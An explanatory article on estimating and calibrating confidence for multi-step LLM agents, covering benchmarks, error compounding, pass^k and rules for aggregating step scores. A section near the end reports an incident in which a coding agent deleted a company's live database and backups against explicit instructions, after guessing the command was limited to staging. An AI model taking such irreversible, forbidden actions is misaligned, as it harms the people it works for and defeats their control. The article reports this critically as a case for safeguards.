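# Calibrated uncertainty for multi-step LLM agents, and how AUROC is used to judge uncertainty estimators

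## What are agents, runs and confidence scores?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An LLM agent uses such a model to carry out a task. It chooses an action, such as searching a database or messaging a customer, reads the result, and repeats this until the task ends. Agents book flights, edit records and fix software, but they often sound no less confident when they fail than when they succeed. Uncertainty quantification for agents means estimating, as a number, how likely each attempt is to succeed.

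The field is young, and most of its methods come from a simpler setting, in which a model answers one question and stops. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) collected 120 papers on the subject and found almost no work on agents from before 2024, but rapid growth after that.

### One booking, step by step

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of simulated customer service, includes a short example from an airline. A customer, played by a second language model, wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day. The agent has been given the airline's policy, which forbids changes to basic economy tickets and allows them to be cancelled only within 24 hours of booking. It queries the database and learns that the ticket is basic economy and was booked 21 hours ago, so it can be cancelled but not changed. The agent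 explains this and asks whether it should cancel the ticket and book a new flight. The customer asks only for the cancellation. The agent sends the command, and the database returns the reservation with the status "cancelled".

A step is one action together with the observation it brings back. The excerpt has three: the query and the record, the question and the reply, the command and the new status. In symbols, a whole attempt is the sequence

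$$(s_0, a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, \dots, a_T, o_T),$$

where $s_0$ is the starting situation (here the policy and the customer's request), $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, and $o_t$ is the observation that follows. Most papers call this sequence a trajectory; a plainer word is run. What counts as an action is broad. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, include searching, asking, calling a function and also silent planning, after which nothing comes back from outside. A run ends when the agent submits an answer, when the customer signs off, or when the agent reaches the goal, depending on the task.

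Benchmarks usually score an agent's run as a whole. Of 44 agent benchmarks that Oh and colleagues surveyed, four judge every turn. In τ-bench, a program checks that the final database matches the one that correct handling would have left, and that the agent's messages contain any information the customer needed. A run that passes both tests gets a 1 and any other run gets a 0. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a run can get a 1 even if the agent breaks the shop's policy, for example by processing a return without first asking the customer to confirm, because the final database is still correct.

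Each run either succeeds or fails, but we can speak of an agent's probability of success because the same agent can do either on the same task. In tests by Yao and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of solving a task eight times out of eight was only about 25%. If the model always solved some tasks and always failed the others, the two figures would be equal. They differ because the agent and the simulated customer both choose their words partly at random, and small early differences can change the rest of the conversation.

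### Where the numbers come from

A confidence score is a number that should be higher when success is more likely, and an uncertainty score is one that should be lower. An uncertainty estimator is any method that produces either. The estimators used for agents are derived from three ways of scoring a single answer. Suppose the agent has to determine whether the airline will still cancel the ticket, and it answers "yes".

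One option is to read the token probabilities. Before an LLM writes a token, it computes a probability for every token it might write next. If "yes" had a probability of 0.9, the confidence is 0.9. For longer answers a common choice is the average negative log-probability,

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(z_i \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_{i-1}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $z_1$ to $z_N$ are the tokens of the answer. This is an uncertainty score, so lower is better. The averaging matters, since a plain product of probabilities shrinks with every extra token and would make long answers look doubtful merely for being long. Strictly speaking, the formula measures how probable the wording was. A model that is sure of a fact but has five good ways to phrase it will spread its probability over all five.

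Another option, called verbalized confidence, is to prompt the model for both an answer and a probability, so that it writes, for example, "Yes, 85% sure". This requires no access to the inside of the model and adds only a few tokens. Its known weakness is overconfidence. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) links this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the stage of training in which people's ratings shape a model's answers.

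The remaining option is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often it gives each answer. If eight of ten sampled answers are "yes", the confidence is 0.8. Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Several methods therefore group the samples by meaning before measuring how much the answers vary. Actions are harder to group than sentences, because two cancellation commands that differ by one character in the reservation number look nearly identical but cancel different reservations.

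Oh and colleagues compare the practical requirements of the three families. Token probabilities require no extra computation, but many of the strongest models do not expose them consistently. Repeated sampling works with any model, but takes too much compute when each sample is a long run rather than a sentence. It is also awkward when the agent's actions have real effects, such as cancelling a booking. Verbalized confidence takes little compute and is available for every model, but there is no theory of why the stated number should be right. With any of these methods, an agent may produce a score at every step, and a further rule is needed to turn these into one score for the run.

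### Calibration and discrimination

A score can be good in two separate respects. Calibration is agreement between stated probability and observed frequency: of the runs that receive 80%, about 80% succeed. Formally, with $c$ for the confidence and $Y$ for the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), an estimator is calibrated if

$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid c = p) = p$$

for every value $p$ that it gives. Discrimination is how well the score separates successes from failures, whatever scale it uses.

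Calibration and the ability to rank successes above failures do not imply each other. Suppose 60 of 100 runs succeed. A base-rate forecast that gives every run 60% is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless for telling which runs failed. An estimator that gives 30% to each of the 60 successes and 20% to each of the 40 failures ranks every success above every failure, so a cut-off at 25% would separate them without error. Yet all its probabilities are wrong, because the runs given 30% always succeed and the runs given 20% never do.

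Poor calibration is easier to fix than an inability to rank runs. Given enough runs with known outcomes, anyone can relabel the 30% as near 100% and the 20% as near 0% without changing the ranking. Relabelling can't fix the base-rate forecast, which gives every run the same score. But until someone relabels the miscalibrated scores, a user who reads "30%" beside a run that is sure to succeed will be misled.

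Lin and colleagues trace the distinction between discrimination and calibration to work on forecasting by the statisticians DeGroot and Fienberg in 1983. Papers on agents now commonly measure the two properties separately. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), for example, measures discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure, and uses a different measure for calibration.

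### Where the uncertainty comes from

Statisticians usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the task itself, and for language models that mostly means ambiguity. For example, a customer who asks for "a cheap flight on Friday" has not said which Friday, or how cheap. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model doesn't know, such as a baggage rule that the airline introduced after the model's training ended. The distinction is useful because an agent can resolve ambiguity by asking the customer, but when it lacks knowledge it needs to look something up or hand the case to somebody else. An agent can't choose between these responses from a single confidence score, such as 0.6, because the score doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

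Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are difficult to measure separately. The classical method compares the predictions of many models that all fit the training data. Uncertainty within each model's predictions counts as aleatoric, and disagreement between the models counts as epistemic. A deployed LLM is a single model, so this method would find no uncertainty from missing knowledge and would attribute all of it to the task. Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as small ensembles of modified copies of the LLM.

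Agents bring in further sources, of which Lin and colleagues list three:

- Tools and environments return noisy, partial or outdated observations. The database might show a seat that another passenger bought a minute ago, and no amount of introspection by the model would reveal it.
- Errors carry forward. If the agent misreads the booking time and concludes that the ticket is 27 hours old, every later step can be sensible in itself and the run still fails.
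- Other agents make claims. An agent that accepts a colleague's confident report takes over the doubt behind it, usually without knowing where it came from. When several agents share the same training, their agreement may be one mistake repeated.

These do not fit neatly into the older division. An unreliable tool's noise looks irreducible during a single query, but the agent can often reduce it by repeating the query or checking a second source. More generally, an agent can act on its uncertainty in a way that a model answering one question cannot. In the airline example, the agent found out whether the customer would accept a cancellation by asking.

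An agent can also be uncertain without being at risk of failing. At many points in a run, it has several good next steps. For example, it could look up the reservation first or ask about dates first. Its token probabilities will be split between them, and repeated samples will disagree, although either choice leads to success. Oh and colleagues count this among the field's open problems, because a high uncertainty score at one step can mean either that the agent doesn't know what to do or that it has several good options.

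### How the benchmarks mark success

To judge a confidence score, researchers need to know which runs succeeded, and benchmarks have different ways of determining success. Most of the evidence on agents and multi-step questions comes from seven benchmarks.

- τ²-bench extends τ-bench with telephone support, where the simulated customer also has tools, such as a switch for airplane mode. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, let each task select its tests, among them the database comparison and the information check from τ-bench; telecom tasks use only assertions about the final state, for instance that the phone has service. With Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, released in March 2026, the company behind the series corrected wrong expected actions and ambiguities in the older tasks, so results from before and after the correction can rest on different labels.
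- BFCL tests whether a model calls functions properly. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, break each call into a syntax tree and check its parts. For tasks with several turns, the documentation of the testing tool EvalScope describes a check of the system's state after every turn.
- WebShop is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million products. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, compute a reward between 0 and 1 from the share of requested attributes, options and price limit that the purchase meets, lowered if the product is of the wrong type. Only a reward of exactly 1 is a success. Waterproof, soft-soled sneakers within budget but in the wrong colour meet three of four conditions and count as a failure.
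- ALFWorld sets household tasks in a text-only world, such as putting a hot potato on the countertop. In the scoring of Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *ALFWorld*, the run succeeds when the object is in the right place and in the right condition. A cold potato on the countertop earns partial credit in a separate measure and no success.
- BrowseComp consists of hard questions that take repeated searching. A derived version, BrowseComp-Plus, has 830 questions and a fixed collection of 100,195 documents; as *Self-Evolving Search Index* (2026) describes the protocol, another language model compares the agent's final answer with a reference answer.
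- HotpotQA, by Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, contains 113,000 questions about Wikipedia articles, each of which requires facts from more than one document. The usual scoring, which *Select, Answer and Explain* (2019) follows, counts exact matches with the reference answer and also measures partial overlap in words.
- StrategyQA asks yes-or-no questions that hide their reasoning steps. The title of *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (2021), which introduced it, is an example: the model has to work out for itself that it should compare two dates. The mark depends on the "yes" or "no" alone, and since a coin would get about half of them right, a correct answer is weak evidence that the reasoning behind it was sound.

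## Why do agents need calibrated confidence over many steps?

An agent that gets almost every step right can still fail most of its runs. Suppose a task takes $T$ steps and the agent succeeds at each with probability $p$. For simplicity, suppose also that the steps are independent and the agent can't repair a failed step. The run then succeeds only if every step does, which has probability $p^T$. A 20-step run succeeds about 36% of the time if $p = 0.95$ and about 82% of the time if $p = 0.99$.

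Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula around to find how long a task an agent can complete with a given chance of success $s$:

$$T \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

An agent has an even chance ($s = 0.5$) of completing a task of about 14 steps if its success rate per step is 95%, 69 steps if it is 99%, and 693 steps if it is 99.9%. Going from 99% to 99.9% would barely change the score on a test of single steps, but it makes the task the agent can manage ten times as long.

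Real agents break both assumptions. If the 95% agent notices and repairs half of its errors, 2.5% of its steps remain wrong, and its chance of success over 20 steps rises from 36% to 60%. If it can retry every failed step once, and the retry also succeeds 95% of the time, the chance rises to 95%. Retries help only when the agent notices the failure and can safely repeat the action. For example, an agent can notice that a search timed out and safely run it again, but it often can't do either with a payment sent to the wrong account.

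Lin and colleagues measured recovery on ALFWorld, a set of text-only household tasks where a built-in planner can compute how many steps remain to the goal. They ran two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with a limit of 50 steps, and looked at the first error in each run. The agents had stated about 85% confidence in the mistaken action. In roughly 60% of the runs with an error, the agent later undid the mistake, meaning that the remaining plan shrank back to its earlier length, but only 10% of Qwen's runs with an error and 8% of Llama's ended in success. The same figures imply that runs without an error succeeded about 78% of the time for Qwen and 71% for Llama. Part of this gap must come from difficulty, since harder tasks produce both more errors and more failures.

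### Longer runs and repeated errors

The formula $p^T$ also assumes that the chance of an error stays the same throughout a run. Logs of ordinary runs are a poor way to test this because a failing run continues until it hits the step limit, so a run's length is both a cause and a result of failure. In the Qwen runs on ALFWorld, for example, the easiest type of task took 16 steps on average and succeeded 97% of the time, while the hardest took 46 steps and succeeded 14% of the time.

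Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the task length. They gave a model a dictionary that maps five-letter words to integers. Each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and five of the seven models almost always got the first turn right. Yet even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that low.

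Accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on, possibly because longer text is harder to process or because the model's own mistakes lead it to make more. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even after a history without errors, so length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but errors in the history lowered their accuracy too.

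Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before each answer did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. The same may not be true of tasks in which the model has to build on its earlier work. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks with failed attempts in the context, and found that performance dropped by 10 to 20%. The new attempts tended to repeat the structure of the old errors, and outside feedback did not remove the effect. The two findings are compatible because a model has to read an earlier attempt to revise it, but doesn't need to look back at earlier answers to do a new sum.

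Agents usually have to read their own history, and *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) describes how a guess recorded at one step looks like an established fact at the next. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures from realistic benchmarks and judged that about 48% of those on ALFWorld and 33% of those on WebShop resembled a pattern of errors leading to further errors, though they caution that such judgements are subjective. Their controlled evidence comes from a synthetic task and models from 2025, so it establishes that the effect exists, but not how large it is for a current agent.

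Model rankings can also change with task length. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) covers 23,392 runs by ten open models on 396 tasks in four duration classes. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest success rate on the short tasks but came fourth on the very long ones, while Llama 3.3 70B rose from fifth to third or fourth. A user who picked the model with the best short-task results would have missed the best one for very long tasks.

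### Average success and consistency

GPT-4o succeeded 61% of the time on a single attempt but only 25% of the time on all eight attempts, so average success and consistency can differ widely. The second figure uses pass^k ("pass hat k"), which Yao and colleagues introduced with τ-bench. It is the probability that all $k$ independent attempts at the same task succeed, averaged over tasks. The older measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of them succeeds. Pass@k suits programming, where a developer can generate ten candidates, test them all and keep one that works, but not customer service, where each customer's single attempt has to succeed.

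Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of solving each task on any attempt. The probability that it solves a task four times in a row, called pass^4, is then $0.6^4$, or about 13%. If the agent instead always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the others, its average success rate is the same, but pass^4 is 60%. Any mixture of the two cases falls in between. A confidence score that depended only on the task could be perfect in the second case but would be useless in the first, where only events within the run could distinguish successes from failures.

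To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task $n$ times and count the successes $c$. They then compute

$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right],$$

which is the share of all possible sets of $k$ runs that contain only successes. With six successes in eight runs and $k = 4$, 15 of the 70 possible sets qualify, so the estimate is 21%. Simply raising the observed 75% to the fourth power gives 32%. That shortcut is too high on average, because chance variation in the observed rate inflates its fourth power.

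In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) score an agent's consistency on a task as $(2\hat{p} - 1)^2$, where $\hat{p}$ is its observed success rate. The score is 1 if the outcome is always the same and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. An agent that solves every task 60% of the time gets 0.04, while one that always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest gets 1. An agent that always fails also gets 1, so the score means little without the success rate. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability, a composite of consistency, robustness to changed conditions and the quality of the agent's stated confidence.

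More recent models are still inconsistent. *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models three attempts at each of 323 tasks in simulated versions of a game platform, a music service and a meeting planner. As in τ-bench, a program compared the final database with the expected one. The table shows five of the models. Its last column is the average cubed, which is what "all three" would be if a model were equally likely to succeed at every task.

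| Model | Average success | At least one of three | All three | All three if tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 87.6% | 58.8% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.0% | 83.0% | 57.6% | 37.4% |
| Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 84.3% | 50.8% | 32.5% |
| Grok 4.5 | 66.1% | 80.5% | 52.3% | 28.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34.5% | 53.6% | 17.3% | 4.1% |

Kimi-K3 solved about 59% of the tasks on every run and 12% on none. It solved the other 29% on some runs but not others, so for those a user can't tell from the task alone whether a given run has worked. In the table, Opus 4.8 also has a higher average than Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 more often succeeds on all three runs.

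### Why step scores cannot simply be multiplied

Multiplying an agent's confidence scores from each step can give a poor estimate of confidence in the whole run, even when every step score is perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues show this with a simple example.

Multiplying calibrated confidences for each step can give the wrong probability that the whole run succeeds. Suppose an agent must succeed at two steps, and a single fair coin flip decides the outcome of both. If heads makes both steps succeed and tails makes both fail, each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 1/2 at each step is calibrated. The product is 1/4, but the run succeeds with probability 1/2. If instead step 1 succeeds only on heads and step 2 only on tails, the step confidences are still calibrated and their product is still 1/4, but the run can never succeed.

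What the product leaves out is the correlation between the steps. If they succeed with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their outcomes have correlation $\rho$, then

$$\Pr(\text{both succeed}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2,$$

where $\sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$ is the standard deviation of the outcome of step $i$. With $p_1 = p_2 = 0.9$ and $\rho = 0.5$, this gives $0.81 + 0.5 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.855$, where the plain product gives 0.81. Given only the two success rates, the truth could be anything from 0.80, if the steps never fail together, to 0.90, if they always do.

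There is a product that is exact as long as no failed step can be repaired. It uses conditional probabilities:

$$\Pr(\text{run succeeds}) = q_1 q_2 \cdots q_T,$$

where $q_t$ is the probability that step $t$ succeeds given that all earlier steps succeeded. In the example with correlation 0.5, $q_1$ is 0.9 and $q_2$ is $0.855/0.9 = 0.95$. Step 2 succeeds in 90% of all runs, but in 95% of the runs in which step 1 succeeded. Calibrated step scores average 90% here, because calibration counts all runs, including those that have already gone wrong.

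For longer runs, Lin and colleagues derive the gap between the conditional probability $q_t$ and the overall success rate $p_t$ of a step:

$$q_t - p_t = \rho_t\sqrt{p_t(1-p_t)}\sqrt{\frac{1-R_{t-1}}{R_{t-1}}}.$$

Here $R_{t-1}$ is the probability that all earlier steps succeeded, and $\rho_t$ is the correlation between success at step $t$ and success at all earlier steps. The last factor is 1/3 when 90% of runs are still free of failures, and 2 when only 20% are, so the same correlation has six times as much effect late in the run. $q_t$ is also hardest to estimate at late steps, because only runs that have not yet failed provide data. With a 95% chance of success at each step, fewer than 400 of 1,000 runs get through 19 steps without a failure.

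Lin and colleagues found this kind of coupling on ALFWorld. They ran each game several times to measure the correlation within a game, separately from differences in difficulty between games. They counted a step as correct unless it took the agent further from the goal. For Qwen3.5-9B, the correlation was small but positive, at 0.035 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.067). Small correlations still had a large effect over many steps. Multiplying the average step success rates gave a 0.490 chance of 20 correct steps, while the actual rate was 0.622. Over 50 steps, the figures were 0.139 and 0.274.

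So the product of the steps' average success rates was lower than the share of runs that succeeded. This can happen when errors lead to more errors, because they then bunch together in the same runs and more of the other runs stay free of them. The extra errors lower the steps' average success rate without making more runs fail, since they happen in runs that have already gone wrong.

In practice, a worse problem with multiplying is that the step scores are often too high. If an agent states 95% confidence at each of four steps but succeeds at 85%, the product of its scores is 81%, while the true figure, for independent steps, is 52%. Lin and colleagues showed this effect in a second experiment, where a model answered chains of four unrelated questions, from either school mathematics or trivia, in one shared conversation or in separate ones. The average gap between stated confidence and success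 rate was 0.16 to 0.20 for single questions and, after multiplication, 0.36 to 0.53 for whole chains. Errors were positively correlated in only one of the four conditions, mathematics in a shared conversation (0.089, with an interval from 0.023 to 0.159), and this evidence is weak because the analysis did not correct for testing four conditions. Even there, compounded overconfidence accounted for 0.468 of the error in the product, and the effect of correlation was a tenth as large.

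All these results depend on what counts as a successful step. On the same Qwen runs, the correlation was 0.035 when a step only had to avoid moving away from the goal, 0.178 when it had to be an action the game allowed, and 0.395 when it had to bring the agent closer to the goal. For Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest criterion gave no clear correlation, while the other two gave about 0.27.

One could also count a step as successful only if the run can still succeed after it. In the version of the coin example where the run cannot succeed, step 1 would then never count as a success, and the false 1/4 would disappear. Lin and colleagues conclude that this definition removes the problem. More precisely, it removes the need to multiply. In the version where both steps succeed on heads, each step still has probability 1/2 and the product is still 1/4, but the last step's label is now the outcome of the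 run, so its probability of 1/2 is already the run's probability of success. However, nobody can observe during a run whether success is still possible, and estimating that is the same problem as estimating confidence in the run.

### What a probability is for

A confidence in the whole run is useful because someone has to decide whether the agent should proceed. Suppose that success is worth 1, failure costs 9 and stopping is worth 0. With success probability $p$, proceeding is worth

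$$p - 9(1-p) = 10p - 9$$

on average, which is positive only if $p$ is above 90%. In general, if success gains $G$ and failure loses $L$, the threshold is $L/(G+L)$. It depends only on the stakes: with equal gain and loss it is 50%, and with a loss of 99 it is 99%.

Suppose an agent reports 95% confidence but is right 70% of the time. Based on its stated confidence, proceeding is worth 0.5 per attempt, but the actual value is $0.7 - 2.7 = -2$. The agent would do better to stop every time, but no one could tell this from its stated confidence. Researchers have found this kind of overconfidence in many agents.

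Calibrated probabilities let an operator compute the right confidence threshold for each action from its stakes. This matters for agents because the stakes change between steps, as when an agent reads a record at one step and issues a refund at the next. If the stakes never changed, a score that only ranks runs well would be enough, because the operator could try different thresholds on past runs and keep the one with the best results. When the stakes vary, using such a score would require a separate set of past runs for every combination of stakes.

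Stopping is also rarely the only alternative. Suppose the agent can run a check that costs 0.1 and reveals for certain whether the action would succeed. It can also hand the case to a person who succeeds 98% of the time and charges 0.3. With the same stakes as before, the options have these average values:

| True chance of success | Proceed | Check, then proceed or stop | Hand over | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
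| 50% | −4.0 | 0.40 | **0.50** | 0 |
| 80% | −1.0 | **0.70** | 0.50 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.5 | **0.85** | 0.50 | 0 |
| 99% | **0.90** | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0 |

The agent should hand over when its confidence is below 60%, check from there to about 99%, and proceed without checking only above that. Having a check that takes little effort raises the threshold for proceeding from 90% to almost 99%. Real checks are less reliable than this one, but Zhang, Choubey and colleagues use a similar idea in their method, where the agent reconsiders an action whenever its stated confidence falls below a threshold, typically between 0.8 and 1.

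The decision to hand over, unlike the decision to stop, depends on the other party's ability. The agent should hand over when its own expected loss is greater than the other party's expected loss plus the loss from involving them. High uncertainty alone is not a sufficient reason, because a case that confuses the agent may confuse the other party just as much.

Asking the user makes sense when the request is ambiguous. Oh and colleagues give the example of an agent that must decide whether to finalize a flight or first ask about dates, budget or layovers. A question takes the customer's time, so the agent should ask only if the answer could change the booking. If every flight on Friday has a layover, there's no point in asking whether the customer minds one on that day, however unsure the agent is of the answer.

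The timing of the estimate also matters. By waiting, the agent gets more evidence about whether it needs help, but it may take an irreversible action first. Lin and colleagues therefore treat handing over as a problem of choosing when to stop waiting. A score that becomes accurate only at the last step may be useful for sorting finished runs, but it can't prevent a wrong payment at step 5.

### Equal risk, different responses

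Two situations with the same chance of error can require different responses. Suppose an agent is 80% sure that it has found the right file to open, and also 80% sure that it has the right recipient for a confidential email. Opening the wrong file causes a loss of 0.1, because the agent can close it again, but sending the email to the wrong person causes a loss of 9. Asking the user prevents the error but causes a loss of 0.2. With a 20% chance of error, asking about the file avoids an average loss of $0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.02$, for a net loss of 0.18. Asking about the email avoids an average loss of $0.2 \times 9 = 1.8$, for a net gain of 1.6.

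Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, call this difference the intervention advantage. For an intervention $i$, such as asking or handing over, and the history $h_t$ of the run up to step $t$, it is

$$A_i(h_t) = \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{do } i, h_t] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{continue}, h_t],$$

where $U$ is the value of the outcome after all costs. A failure probability bears only on the second term. It describes what will happen if the agent continues, and leaves open whether anything else would turn out better. If the only alternative is to stop, and stopping always has the same value, then higher risk always means a higher advantage and a threshold on risk is enough. With other options, that no longer holds.

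Researchers can't measure the intervention advantage from ordinary logs, which record only what happened after the action that was taken. Zhang, Wan and colleagues replayed ALFWorld runs up to a chosen point, then tried letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert, and quitting. Where a trained predictor put the probability of failure above 0.7, handing over was the best option at 46% of points and quitting at 48%. The expert could still rescue the run in the first group, while nobody could in the second, but the two groups were mixed together across the whole range of predicted probabilities.

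Recalibrating the scores would not separate them, because it keeps the scores in the same order, so a cut-off cannot divide them in a new way. When Zhang, Wan and colleagues recalibrated a confidence score, its calibration error fell from 0.463 to 0.006, but decisions based on it did not improve, even with new cut-offs. The experiment used an idealized expert, which makes interventions look more valuable than they might be in practice. On two question-answering benchmarks, where the only intervention was to have the same model check its answer, training a controller on the outcomes of interventions improved decisions much less.

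Intervening can also do harm. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) reports that interrupting agents that usually succeed made them succeed less often.

### A deletion in nine seconds

An incident in April 2026 at PocketOS, which provides software for car rental businesses, shows the damage an agent can do when it takes an irreversible action based on a mistaken belief. Chandler (2026) reported in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When the agent ran into a credential mismatch, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. That volume held the live customer database. The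 agent had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them.

The founder, Jer Crane, wrote that a single command deleted both the database and its backups, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*. When he asked the agent why, it said it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only" and had not verified this, according to robotcentral's *AI agent goes rogue*. The agent gave this explanation afterwards, so it is weak evidence of what led to the command, though it fits the rest of the story, in which an agent working on a test system deleted live data.

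Crane put more of the blame on the systems around the model. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* explained that Railway's interface let one command erase a volume without confirmation, the backups were on the same volume as the data, and the agent's access credentials worked across environments. PC Gamer's *Here we go again AI deletes entire company database and all backups* reported that the incident ended well and credited Railway's involvement.

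There is no record of a confidence score from before the deletion, so it is unknown whether the agent was miscalibrated. But the incident does show how quickly the intervention advantage can vanish. Asking Crane before running the command would have taken a few minutes and saved the database, but nine seconds later it was too late for a question to help.

The database example also shows the limits of deciding by confidence. If losing the database is 10,000 times as bad as finishing the task is good, the agent should proceed only if it is more than 99.99% confident that the deletion is safe. Supporting that figure with data, at the usual 95% confidence level, would take about 30,000 comparable deletions with no failures. For actions like these, Lin and colleagues describe a cruder safeguard that doesn't depend on the agent's confidence at each step. The operator sorts commands by how much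 damage they could do and withholds the most dangerous ones from the agent.

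## How is confidence in a whole run computed?

The simplest way to score a whole run is to multiply its step scores, but Lin and colleagues showed that the product can be too high or too low. So researchers have also tried combining the scores by a different rule, weighting them by how well the run is going, training a model on past runs, repeating the run and measuring agreement, and asking the agent to assess its own work.

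### Fixed rules

An aggregation rule turns the step scores into one score for the run. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, define the common ones. With $c_t$ for the confidence at step $t$ of a run with $T$ steps, they are

$$g_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t c_t, \qquad g_{\min} = \min_t c_t, \qquad g_{\text{last}} = c_T, \qquad g_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\sum_t w_t c_t}{\sum_t w_t}.$$

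Setting $w_t = t$ gives later steps more weight, and $w_t = T - t + 1$ gives earlier steps more.

Suppose an airline agent cancels a ticket in five steps. It finds the reservation (confidence 0.95) and works out from a timestamp with no time zone that the customer booked less than 24 hours ago (0.40). It then tells the customer that the ticket can be cancelled (0.90), asks for confirmation (0.90) and sends the command (0.95). The rules give very different results:

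| Rule | Confidence in the run |
|---|---|
| Last step | 0.95 |
| Weighted mean, later steps count more | 0.85 |
| Mean | 0.82 |
| Weighted mean, earlier steps count more | 0.79 |
| Minimum | 0.40 |
| Product | 0.29 |

The rules can also rank runs differently. Compared with a run that has a confidence of 0.80 at every step, the airline run ranks higher by the mean and by the last step, but lower by the minimum.

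The right rule here depends on what happened after step 2, which none of the rules takes into account. If the airline's system rejects late cancellations and accepted this one, the doubt about the time zone is gone and 0.95 is reasonable. If the system accepts any cancellation, the agent is still relying on a guess and 0.40 is closer.

Long runs also make the mean and the minimum less reliable. In a 50-step run with one score of 0.40 and 49 of 0.95, the mean is 0.94, so it barely reflects the one seriously doubtful step. The minimum can be too low, because a longer run has more chances to include a low score that doesn't matter.

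Zhang, Choubey and colleagues computed confidence in a whole run from the last step's confidence, the mean over all steps or the minimum, using the same runs of a ReAct agent, which alternates written reasoning with actions. On ALFWorld, AUROC (the chance that a random successful run gets a higher score than a random failed one) was 0.913 for the last step, 0.783 for the mean and 0.667 for the minimum. The minimum was the best calibrated, with an average gap between confidence and success rate of 0.255, compared with 0.286 for the mean and 0.306 for the last step. This is probably because the minimum lowers scores that are generally too high. The last step's higher AUROC may come partly from the 50-step limit, which cuts off many failed runs in the middle of the task, whereas successful runs end when the agent reaches the goal.

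The best rule also depends on what the score measures. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* separates uncertainty about the agent's action from uncertainty about the user's request. When it uses a single step's score for the whole run, it takes the last step's score for action uncertainty and the first step's for request uncertainty.

These rules need no extra model calls once the step scores exist.

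### SAUP: weighting steps by the agent's situation

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, give more weight to uncertainty at steps where the run seems to be going wrong. The name stands for Situation Awareness Uncertainty Propagation. The uncertainty of the run is a weighted root mean square,

$$U_{\text{run}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (W_t U_t)^2},$$

where $U_t$ is the uncertainty at step $t$, computed from the average log-probability of the tokens in the agent's reasoning and action, and $W_t$ is the step's weight. Squaring makes large values count for more. For simplicity, take one minus the confidence as the uncertainty in the airline example. The plain mean is then 0.18 and the root mean square with equal weights is 0.28. Doubling the weight of the doubtful step 2 raises the result to 0.54, and halving it lowers the result to 0.15.

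The weights come from two distances. One measures how far the run has drifted from the original question, and the other how poorly the observation fits the action that produced it. Zhao and colleagues compute both with a version of RoBERTa, a small language model, that was trained to find answers in a text. The simplest form of SAUP uses the sum of the two distances as the weight.

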